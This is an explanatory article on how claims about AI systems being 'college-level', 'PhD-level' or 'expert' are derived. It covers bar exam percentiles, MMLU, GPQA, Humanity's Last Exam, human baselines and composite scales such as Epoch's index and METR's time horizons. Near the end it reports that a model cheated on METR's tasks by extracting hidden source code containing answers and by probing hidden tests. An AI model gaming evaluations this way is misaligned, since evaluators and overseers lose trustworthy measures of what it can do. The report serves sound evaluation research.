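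He had more serious doubts about the essay marks. Official graders follow detailed guidelines for each question, and they first mark 30 practice essays, without knowing who wrote them, until they agree on what deserves which mark. Katz and colleagues were lawyers, but they reported no training in bar exam grading and no rubric. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" that Maryland publishes from real candidates. The marks those answers received are unknown. The researchers also knew they were marking a machine's work, and they gave GPT-4 the parts of each question one at a time because it wrote fuller answers that way.

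Katz and colleagues concede that they could not replicate the official process. They say they marked conservatively, other lawyers who saw samples gave equal or higher marks, and anyone can read the answers online. This is enough to support the claim that GPT-4 passed, because the written score would have to be too high by more than 28 points to bring the total below 270.

The percentile is much more sensitive to small changes in score, because so many candidates score near the average. In that range, one scaled point moves a candidate by more than two percentile points. If stricter examiners had given GPT-4 an average of 3.7 instead of 4.2, its written score would have fallen from 140 to about 123 under the conversion that Katz and colleagues used. Under Martínez's model, that would have lowered it from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to about the 12th.

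In May 2023, when Martínez's paper was still a draft, Katz and Bommarito rejected his conclusion. They stood by the 90th percentile and called it conservative, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They said they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. If scores fell after 2019, GPT-4 would rank higher among more recent candidates. But neither reason answers the main objection that most February candidates had already failed once. Both sides agreed that the lack of published score distributions makes any percentile uncertain.

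Martínez also lowered the estimate for GPT-3.5, to about the 2nd percentile of first-time test-takers, so most of GPT-4's large improvement over it remains.

### Why a licensing exam works for people

Even a correct percentile is only a rank on an exam. The Uniform Bar Exam doesn't test how someone handles a client who withholds an embarrassing fact or a case that lasts two years, and it doesn't test the law of any particular state. Regulators still accept it, partly because of what else they know about the candidates, who have typically spent at least seven years in higher education, including law school, and passed many other checks before taking the exam.

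Medicine relies on the same reasoning. *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?*, a 2026 study of exams for physical, occupational and speech therapists, cites research in which passing a licensing exam correlated with better patient outcomes. This makes sense for people. The exam tests pharmacology, but students who learn enough of it to pass have usually also spent years on wards, where they learned to notice when a patient is getting worse.

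The correlation between doctors' exam marks and patient outcomes may not carry over to language models, because a model learns from text and whatever exercises its developer adds, without working on a hospital ward. Researchers would have to check whether models with higher marks also help patients more, for example in trials of medical advice given to real users.

Researchers sometimes match a model's score to a stage of human training without converting it to a percentile. *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a 2026 study of an exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons, mentions that GPT-3.5 averaged 54.3% on earlier exam papers, "equivalent to" doctors in their first year of specialist training. A first-year trainee with that mark can examine a swollen knee and knows when to call a senior colleague, but the mark is no evidence that GPT-3.5 could do either. Models also have faults that are rare among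 trainees with the same marks, such as inventing references.

Martínez adds that people take the bar exam from memory, while GPT-4 had in effect read the books and could take it "open-book". This difference matters if the exam is meant to test understanding, because recall may not indicate understanding in a model as it does in a person. Someone who just wants a correct answer has less reason to care, since the model will have the same memory when it is used on the job.

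A model's memory of what it has read is also far from perfect. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a small model specialised in Japanese law whose score on the country's bar exam rose by 17 to 25 points when it could look up sources. A model that remembered those sources perfectly would have gained much less. The final version scored 129 on the 2024 exam, compared with roughly 115 to 118 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the general models may not have had the same access to sources.

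Over two years of exam papers, the Japanese model scored 87% in civil law and only 49% in constitutional law, not far above the 40% minimum that candidates need in each subject. The Uniform Bar Exam generally has no such minimum, so a high score on one half can make up for a low score on the other. This risk is tolerable for people because most candidates who are good at one half are decent at the other, but GPT-4's results were much more uneven.

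### Newer models

On many multiple-choice exams, comparing models with people no longer helps much in judging which model is better. *Performance stability despite iteration*, a 2026 study of Chinese medical exams, cites scores on the US medical licensing exam of 60.0% for GPT-3.5, 81.1% for GPT-4 and 90.4% for GPT-4o, against an average of 59.3% for medical students. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared models with the top human scorers on four objective law exams in India, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat them on all four. Once models outscore everyone who took an exam, percentiles can't show which of those models is better.

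The results are less even across countries and specialties. GPT-5 scored 74.5% on a 2025 Iranian exam for specialists in internal medicine, only about six points more than GPT-4o. A pass may also be the wrong standard for a tool. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, a 2026 study of Japan's medical exam, cites a review in which GPT-4 averaged about 81% across several national licensing exams. It also cites earlier research arguing that a dependable teaching tool should consistently exceed 95%. Regulators can license a doctor who gets one question in five wrong because that doctor will have supervisors and can look things up, but a student who learns from a chatbot may not have those protections.

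The best people still outscore models on written exams, or did until recently. In the Indian study, five graders marked Gemini 2.5 Pro's written papers, and all five totals were 9 to 50 marks below the top candidates' totals.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, early 2026) describes a Thai study that avoided most of the problems Martínez had found with the grading of GPT-4's essays. Trained bar examiners wrote three new questions, so no model could have seen them. Eight models and 42 people preparing for the bar answered them. The researchers copied the models' answers into the same booklets the people used, and the examiners marked everything under the official rules without knowing that models had taken part.

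The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the people 12.0. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each scored 20, one point less than the best person. According to the study's score table, three of the eight models reached the pass mark of 15 (the text gives two), as did 15 of the 42 people. So on average these models scored about as well as candidates who were still studying, most of whom failed. However, three questions on one area of law are a small sample, and the models had no access to legal sources.

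Even here, the marks depended on the examiner. Three of the answers reached the right conclusion but did not cite the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave them 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. GPT-5.4 Pro passed with 16 points, so a disagreement of that size on a single question could have changed its result to a fail. Grading by language models would not have revealed this disagreement, because none of the 26 models that graded the same answers consistently applied the stricter standard.

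The reference population is easier to get right when authorities publish exam results. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a set of Taiwanese professional exams that includes the essay paper for judges, prosecutors and lawyers, uses official statistics on the people who took the exams from 2021 to 2024. It excludes the 2020 essays because that year's statistics followed a different system.

Doctors and academics ran most of these newer tests. Kafagi, Atassi and Kafagi (2026), in *Performance of large language models*, gave GPT-5.2 and three rival models a simulated British exam for urologists several times each, to measure their consistency as well as their accuracy. The leading developers now report other results, such as the contest mathematics and occupational tasks in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5. Bar exam questions still appear in more specialised work. *Thomson* (2026), which presents a model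 with a suite of legal tests, includes 608 of them, alongside tasks that the developer designed with legal experts, such as deciding whether a cited passage supports or contradicts a court's opinion.

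## Where labels such as undergraduate and PhD level come from

The difficulty of a test's questions and the scores of the people who take it can suggest different academic levels. Specialists may get a third of the questions wrong on a test that other specialists wrote for them, and some tests have never been given to specialists. Many descriptions of AI as college-level or PhD-level go back to three benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Each got its label and human score in a different way.

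### MMLU

Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). The questions cover 57 subjects, some of which have a level in their name based on the source of the questions. Professional Psychology uses practice questions for a psychologists' licensing exam. High School Psychology has questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, and College Mathematics has questions like those in the GRE mathematics exam. Advanced Placement courses teach introductory university material to high-school students, so their exam questions could be labelled "high school" based on who takes them or "college" based on what they cover.

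Hendrycks and colleagues give two human scores. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, got 34.5% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers estimated "expert-level" accuracy at 89.8% without having a group of experts take the test. They used 95th-percentile scores from the original exams, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exam, and made an "educated guess" where they had no such score.

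The 89.8% therefore describes an imaginary person in the top 5% of candidates in every subject from law to chemistry. An ordinary candidate would score much lower, as the 59.3% average for medical students in *Performance stability despite iteration* suggests.

In 2020 the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, nine points above the crowd workers and 46 points below the estimate for experts. A writer could therefore have cited the same paper to call the model better or worse than humans, depending on which group they compared it with.

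The model also did not fit any one stage of education, though Murati compared it to a toddler and Altman to a high-school student. It scored 69% in US foreign policy but 26% in college chemistry, about what guessing would give. Nine of its ten weakest subjects were scientific or technical and relied on mathematics or calculation. It could recite the rule for the order of operations, yet it gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2.

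### GPQA

MMLU's highest label is "professional". The PhD label fits GPQA better, because people who had or were pursuing doctorates in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its questions, and others with the same background tried to answer them. According to the GPQA paper, as quoted by the blog From the New World, these experts got 65% right in their own field, or 74% after an allowance for clear mistakes, while skilled people from other fields got 34%. The benchmark directory LabIndex says the people from other fields had unrestricted web access. They still scored only nine points above chance, which is why GPQA's creators call the questions "Google-proof".

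Specialists get a typical "PhD-level" question, in this sense, right about two times in three. They scored 65% when answering questions only in their own subject. If a physicist scored 65% on the physics questions and 34% on everything else, and the three subjects were equally common, the physicist's total would be about 44%. A model that scores 65% on the full test therefore does as well overall as the specialists did in their own subjects, and has more breadth than any of them.

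Developers usually report results on a subset of GPQA called GPQA Diamond. Vals AI, a company that tests models, describes it as the questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of the outsiders did. This selection is meant to keep questions that are hard but sound, but it also raises the experts' score because it uses their own answers to decide which questions to keep. The experts scored 65% on the full set, while LabIndex gives their accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%.

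To see how this works, imagine that all the questions are equally hard and every expert has a 65% chance of answering each one. If the creators keep only the questions that two experts both got right, those two experts score 100% on the subset. A new expert would still score 65%. Real questions vary in difficulty, and the selection also throws out confusing ones, so new experts would probably do somewhat better than 65% on Diamond, but not as well as the people whose answers shaped it. (The original experts' figure is below 100%, so the rule must have let in some questions that an expert had missed.)

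Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a public collection of AI tests, gives a third figure, a human expert baseline of 69.7%, and attributes it to the GPQA paper. This can't be the average score of the same experts who averaged 81.3% on the same 198 questions. A new group of experts would be expected to score about this much, but the documentation doesn't describe the people who were tested.

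Whether a model has overtaken the experts depends on which expert score it is compared with. In December 2025 Inspect Evals reported Diamond scores of 65.2% for GPT-5.1, 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 92.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 equals the experts' score on the full set but falls short of both their Diamond scores, 69.7% and 81.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats the lower Diamond score but not the higher one, and Gemini 3 Pro beats all three. By June 2026, according to LabIndex, the best models had reached 93% to 94%, also above all three expert scores.

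### Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA's creators selected questions that outsiders failed, but for *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) selected questions that AI models failed. They report that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, along with co-authorship of the paper.

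The label "PhD-level" fits some questions in Humanity's Last Exam better than others. Under the exam's guidelines, questions typically need graduate-level expertise *or* test very specific knowledge, including historical details, trivia and local customs. One sample question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. An excellent zoologist might not know the answer and would have to look it up or dissect a specimen.

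Before contributors could submit a question, they had to test it on leading models of the day, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could qualify even if one model answered it correctly, since that might be luck. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions qualified. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped to improve the questions and reduce them to a public set of 2,500.

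Roughly four out of five attempts never reached a human reviewer. Some were probably repeated tries at the same question, but the models must have answered many of the questions experts wrote to stump them. The low scores at launch, such as GPT-4o's 2.7%, measure performance on the questions that remained. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are partly low by design.

### How selection affects later progress

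This kind of selection can also make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model can never answer half the questions in a pool of 100 and has a 50% chance on each of the others, so its true score is 25%. The organisers run it once and remove the 25 questions it gets right, which leaves it with a score of zero on the other 75. If they run the same model again, it will get about half of the 25 remaining questions that it can sometimes answer, and its score will rise to about 17%.

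Phan and colleagues give the same explanation for why models scored above zero on questions chosen to be too hard for them, and warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Models that played no part in the selection have a further advantage, because nobody removed the questions they could answer. On the questions without images, o1 scored 7.8%, while DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which the organisers had not used as filters, scored 8.5% and 13.4%. Some of o3-mini's lead may come from the selection rather than from greater ability, but the scores alone don't show how much.

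The later gains are too large to explain this way. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the 2026 version of the paper, reports 25.3% for GPT-5. In early 2026 the top score on the exam's public leaderboard was about 38%, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on a different reasoning benchmark. Phan and colleagues had thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, so progress on that leaderboard was a little slower than they had imagined.

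o3-mini's 13.4% is a fair starting point for measuring the rise, because the organisers had not chosen the questions to make it fail. The improvement from there to 38% is still big. GPT-5's score is nine times GPT-4o's 2.7%, but that ratio means little because the selection of questions pushed GPT-4o's score towards zero.

Some later models may have scored higher because the exam's public questions were in their training data, but Claude 4 Sonnet, which was also released after the exam, scored only 7.8%.

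### The 90% score for human experts

Some papers compare these results with a human score. *ReThinker* (2026), which describes a system for answering scientific questions, puts the average accuracy of human experts on Humanity's Last Exam at more than 90%, but does not describe who took the test. Phan and colleagues report no human score, and neither does the 2026 version, so the 90% figure does not appear to be a measurement.

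It is also hard to reconcile with the organisers' own checks. They had experts from leading US universities review samples of 200 questions, and the question writers could respond to objections. In the final estimate, experts disagreed with the official answer to 15.4% of the questions. An expert who disagrees with the official answer will normally lose the mark, so even specialists who could answer everything else would score about 85%. Given a sample of 200 questions, there is only a slim chance that the true maximum is above 90%. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was about 18%.

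The 2026 version nonetheless describes a marked gap between the models and the "expert human frontier". This is defensible if the frontier means the contributors' combined knowledge, since each question had at least one contributor who claimed to know the answer. A single professor could not be expected to score 90%, because the exam covers more than a hundred subjects and most professors know only a few of them well.

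### Who counts as the human

A human baseline depends on the people, the conditions, and how researchers combine the answers, so a paper could report several different figures as "expert performance" from the same answers. If three experts each have a 65% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of one another, their average score is 65%. If the researchers count a question as solved when at least two of the three get it right, the score is 72%. If they count it when anyone does, the score is 96%.

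In *Position* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues checked how well researchers handle such choices. They drew up a checklist from work on measurement and applied it to 115 human baselines in studies of AI models. An earlier workshop version, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (2025), covered 113. According to the lay summary of *Position*, most of the comparisons "aren't very trustworthy". Many studies tested too few people, or in effect gave people and models different tasks.

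Either fault can easily change the conclusion. If individual experts' scores vary with a standard deviation of 12 points, the average of four experts has a standard error of six points, so a model five points above that average may not be better than experts in general. When the tasks differ, a person who gets no sample questions takes a harder test than a model that gets five. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU with up to five sample questions and answers in each subject, but about 37.7% without them, only three points above the crowd workers.

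Pay and motivation also affect people's scores. Someone doing small online jobs has little reason to spend ten minutes on a question about contract law, so a low score may reflect effort more than ability. Web access can turn a test of knowledge into a test of research skills. Readers can allow for these factors only if researchers report them, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, recommends stating the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under.

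*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a recent benchmark, comes much closer to this standard. It tests how well models design experiments in AI research, a skill Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental taste. In each of eight tasks, the participant gets a fixed problem, such as improving a model's training data, and decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent writes the code, so programming ability shouldn't affect the result much.

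The researchers recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each person was paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task. Like the models, they had 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip, within 120 hours overall. They had the same coding agent as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

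Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best human attempt at each task with an average over six runs of each model. That baseline is harder to beat than an average expert, but the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, still beat it. To reach the same score, the expert typically needed 2.3 times as much computing as the model (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For the second-placed model, Fable 5.1, the ratio was 1.68 on the seven tasks it didn't refuse, but the interval extended down to 0.76, so it may be no better than the experts.

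Two or three people per task is still few, and a different group might have set a higher or lower baseline. The experts were also barred from using AI, although many now use it in their work. They cost an average of $9,123 per attempt, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn report all this, so readers can judge what the claim "better than experts" covers.

Their results also depend heavily on the measure, even with the same people as the baseline. The best models' advantage has doubled every three months since December 2025 when measured by the computing needed to reach a given score, but only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration, when measured by the quality of the final result.

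### Whether PhD-level answers show PhD-level ability

Universities award doctorates for original research, not for answering hard questions, so a model that answers them doesn't necessarily have the ability of someone with a doctorate. Yet the usual argument for calling a model "PhD-level" is that it can answer questions so hard that only people with doctorates can.

GPQA illustrates the difference. Its experts got about a third of the questions in their own fields wrong, but that doesn't call their degrees into question. A model that scores 94% is far better than they are at answering such questions, and it would be well past PhD level if that were what a doctorate certified. But a doctorate requires a thesis, and a GPQA score doesn't show whether the model could write one.

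The format also excludes most of what doctoral students do. Humanity's Last Exam bans open-ended questions and requires short answers that a program can check. This is sensible for a benchmark, but somebody else has already chosen the problem, made it precise and established that it has an answer. A doctoral student may spend a year on those steps. Some questions draw on the contributors' own unpublished experiments, so a model may have to predict what a researcher found, but it never has to decide what to investigate. Humanity's Last Exam acknowledges that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

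Researchers also need to know when they might be wrong. Models taking the exam have to state their confidence in each answer, and those tested when it launched were far too confident. GPT-4o's calibration error, which measures the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 89 percentage points, meaning it was almost certain of answers that were almost always wrong. GPT-5's error was much lower, at 50 points, but that is still a serious fault in anyone who has to decide which results to trust.

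TasteVal resembles research more closely than any set of short-answer questions does, and its results are mixed. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The researchers also hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, which is closer to real research. The computing advantage of the two models they tested then fell by half or more, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

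They also had a model classify 540 of the AI models' solutions, and it found none with a truly new component. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so this result doesn't show that AI can't do original work. Most of the experts combined published methods, as the better models did. Neither group had to choose the problem, and 40 hours of computing is little time for a discovery.

None of this makes the tests useless. Generalists fail GPQA by design, which shows that the questions need special knowledge, but not that knowledge is enough to answer them. The blog From the New World goes too far in the other direction when it argues from this failure that GPQA can't measure reasoning. At least one sample question also takes fairly laborious reasoning. A reader of the blog, an organic chemist with a PhD, thought most of their colleagues would have missed the answer unless they wrote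 out all the possible molecules, and maybe even then.

On Humanity's Last Exam, models' accuracy rose steadily with the length of their reasoning, up to about 16,000 tokens, and then fell. The rise is some evidence that the exam tests more than memory, because longer reasoning should help much less with recall alone. The decline may simply mean that models reason longest on the questions they can't answer.

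The tests also distinguish between models of different ability. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance on MMLU, while the largest scored 19 percentage points above chance, and today's best models exceed 90%. On GPQA, people with a search engine answered a third of the questions correctly, and models now answer more than nine in ten correctly. Memorised questions and selection effects may explain some of these gains, but are very unlikely to explain most of them. A chemist with a question about a reaction can reasonably expect more help from a model that scores 94% than from one that scores 40%, whether or not either score is comparable to a doctorate.

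Higher scores also seem to go with better research skills. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models with higher scores on an index combining many benchmarks were more efficient at designing experiments. The fit was close, but newer models tend to be better at almost everything, which would produce such a pattern on its own. The result is much weaker evidence that, of two models released in the same month, the one with the higher index score is the better researcher.

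## Scales that combine many tests into one level

MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam each test a small part of what a model can do, and they can put the same model at different levels. To describe a system as a whole, researchers have to combine evidence from many tests. Some rely on expert judgment, some compare the system with percentiles of skilled people, and some fit a statistical curve to hundreds of scores. Others measure tasks by how long they take people, or report a profile of separate abilities instead of a single number.

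### Stages judged by experts

The OECD, which runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They cover nine human abilities: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; critical thinking and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking); knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each ability has a five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information as Google Search does. Level 5 requires a system to reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

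A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts rate AI on each scale at the highest level where it performs robustly and reliably. They use good benchmarks where these exist, along with competitions and studies of individual systems, and fill the gaps with their own judgement. The gaps are largest near the top of the scales, where many of the skills have no test, so the ratings depend most on judgement at the levels that would matter most for a claim that AI had caught up with people.

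OECD's *From PISA to AI* rates large language models at level 3 for language. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* explains that GPT-4o was not rated higher because it makes things up and has little ability to keep learning. The highest creativity rating, also level 3, went to systems such as AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising ways to win at board games. For problem solving, older programs that follow explicit rules are rated level 2 and language models only level 1.

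Each scale's overall rating describes the best that any type of system can do, so no single system has all nine ratings. For example, AlphaZero plays chess better than chatbots do but can't write a letter. The levels are also hard to compare across scales because, as the OECD acknowledges, some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

Expert ratings are slow to produce, and these have aged quickly. The OECD set them in November 2024, so they leave out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, and it planned a first update for early 2026. The experts rated language models at level 1 for problem solving because the models were brittle and made things up. That rating looks badly out of date now that an OpenAI model has reportedly solved several hundred open mathematical problems, as of October 2026, but leading models still fail about one in seven families of elementary prompts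 on Humanity's First Exam.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI", which classifies systems by how well they perform and how broad their abilities are. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes its upper levels. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The level below "Competent" is "Emerging", for systems that roughly match an unskilled person.

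A system can have one level for narrow ability and another for general ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a narrow Virtuoso. A general Expert would have to reach the 90th percentile on most tasks. The version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the best language models as Competent at a few narrow tasks, including short essays and simple code. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that systems of about 2024 had only reached Emerging for general ability.

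The thresholds are less precise than they look because they depend on percentiles that few tests can provide. For example, GPT-4's level on the bar exam alone depends on who counts as "skilled adults". On Martínez's estimates, the model would be Expert compared with February candidates, Competent compared with first-time candidates, and just short of Competent compared with those who passed. The last group probably fits the phrase best.

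Assigning a general level would require deciding which tasks to include and then finding a defensible percentile for most of them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind scale, acknowledges that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance. The OECD similarly objects that the top level is hard to check because it requires a system to outperform 100% of humans.

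According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticised the scale for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees instead. For example, a model with expert skill in half of all office tasks is hardly narrow, but it falls short of "most tasks".

OpenAI has its own list of five stages, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024. The first stage is chatbots that can hold a conversation, and the second is "reasoners", which solve problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools. The third is agents that act on a user's behalf, the fourth is systems that can produce innovations, and the fifth is systems that can do the work of a whole organisation.

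The DeepMind levels have a necessary order, because any system at the 90th percentile has also passed the 50th. OpenAI's stages describe different kinds of work, so they may not arrive in sequence. Many people manage a shop without doctoral-level reasoning. An AI system might run a simple business before it made a discovery, or make discoveries in mathematics while it was still unreliable at booking a trip. A system that reached stage four might therefore be unable to do everything in stage three.

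### Pooling scores with statistics

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't need experts to define its levels. Epoch AI based it on item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. The method estimates the students' ability and the exams' difficulty at the same time.

Suppose one model took only an old benchmark, another took only a new one, and a third took both. The third model's scores show how much harder the new benchmark is, which makes it possible to compare the other two models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first applied this idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores that covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

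Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score it expects a model to get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. A computer looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. The current version produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval.

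Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

On any one benchmark, each extra point on the index multiplies the odds, the ratio of expected successes to failures, by a fixed factor of e^α. This factor is about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI. Because the factor applies to the odds, a point on the index has no fixed value in percentage points.

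The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points is the gap between those two models. A model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130, and no number on the scale marks the level of a graduate or an average person. Epoch considers absolute values meaningless by themselves but finds comparisons between models meaningful. In theory, a jump from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

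Before fitting the curve, Epoch rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers present AI capabilities, reports that the index uses each model's best score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. The index therefore reflects a model's best performance, which may be well above what someone gets from the cheapest setting.

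The formula fits the data fairly well for something so simple. It accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The ranking doesn't seem to depend much on Epoch's choice of benchmarks. *Messier* (2026) fitted a similar but simpler formula to results on individual tasks from a different mix of benchmarks, and its ranking of 74 models closely matched Epoch's.

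Ho and colleagues also used the scale to look for changes in the speed of progress, which is difficult with single benchmarks because they saturate quickly. They found that the best models' capability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. When they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average, so the result, though notable, needs support from other evidence.

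Faults in the benchmarks, including wrong answer keys and contamination, also affect the index. Developers can train for popular tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the leaders than they are. The choice of tests matters too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

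### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, reports capability in a more familiar unit, time. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

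Models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, which can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and k is how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, the probability is one half. This is the ECI formula again, with the logarithm of h as the ability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty. The important change is that METR gets the difficulty from people's working time, whereas Epoch infers it from the models' own scores.

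METR can also use the same curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That length is h divided by 4^(1/k), because the model succeeds four times for every failure. If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon is three hours when k is 1 and 45 minutes when k is 0.5. Even with the steeper curve, where k is 1, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about seven minutes. Someone who relied on the 12-hour figure and gave the model tasks of that length without checking the results would get failed work about half the time.

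eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the number is also not how long a model can run. A model may take minutes to finish a task that takes a person three hours.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predicted time horizons well, accounting for 85% of the variation in the horizon's logarithm. GPQA Diamond scores alone accounted for 75%. Around the launch of the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise in the ECI appeared as exponential growth in the horizon. Neither description of progress is more correct, because the two scales use different units.

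Time horizon estimates have always been rough. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The uncertainty grows much larger when a model can do most of the tasks, because only the longest ones still show where it begins to fail.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests checked.

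METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted those attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

A few long tasks can have such a large effect because they determine where the curve crosses 50%. If the model seems to succeed at most of them, the curve barely drops across the range of task lengths METR tested, and METR has to extrapolate far beyond that range to find the 50% point. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated removed all the data for several of these tasks.

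None of the three treatments shows whether the model could have done the work honestly. Counting cheating as a failure or a success means assuming an answer to that question. METR did not consider any of the numbers robust, and instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The cheating was also a finding about the model's propensity to cheat, which a time horizon does not measure.

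### Profiles of separate abilities

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) measures a model on several scales instead of giving it a single number. Its method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates what each test item demands and then finds the level of each demand at which a model starts to fail.

It uses 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty: how unusual an item is and how long it takes. Each scale has a written rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5 and above, with three examples of each level. For example, a classic psychology puzzle that asks where Sally will look for a marble someone moved while she was out might need level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth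 rating covers how hard an item's answer is to guess.

The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings on the 18 scales. They asked five people to rate a sample of the items and reach a consensus. GPT-4o's average agreement with that consensus was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

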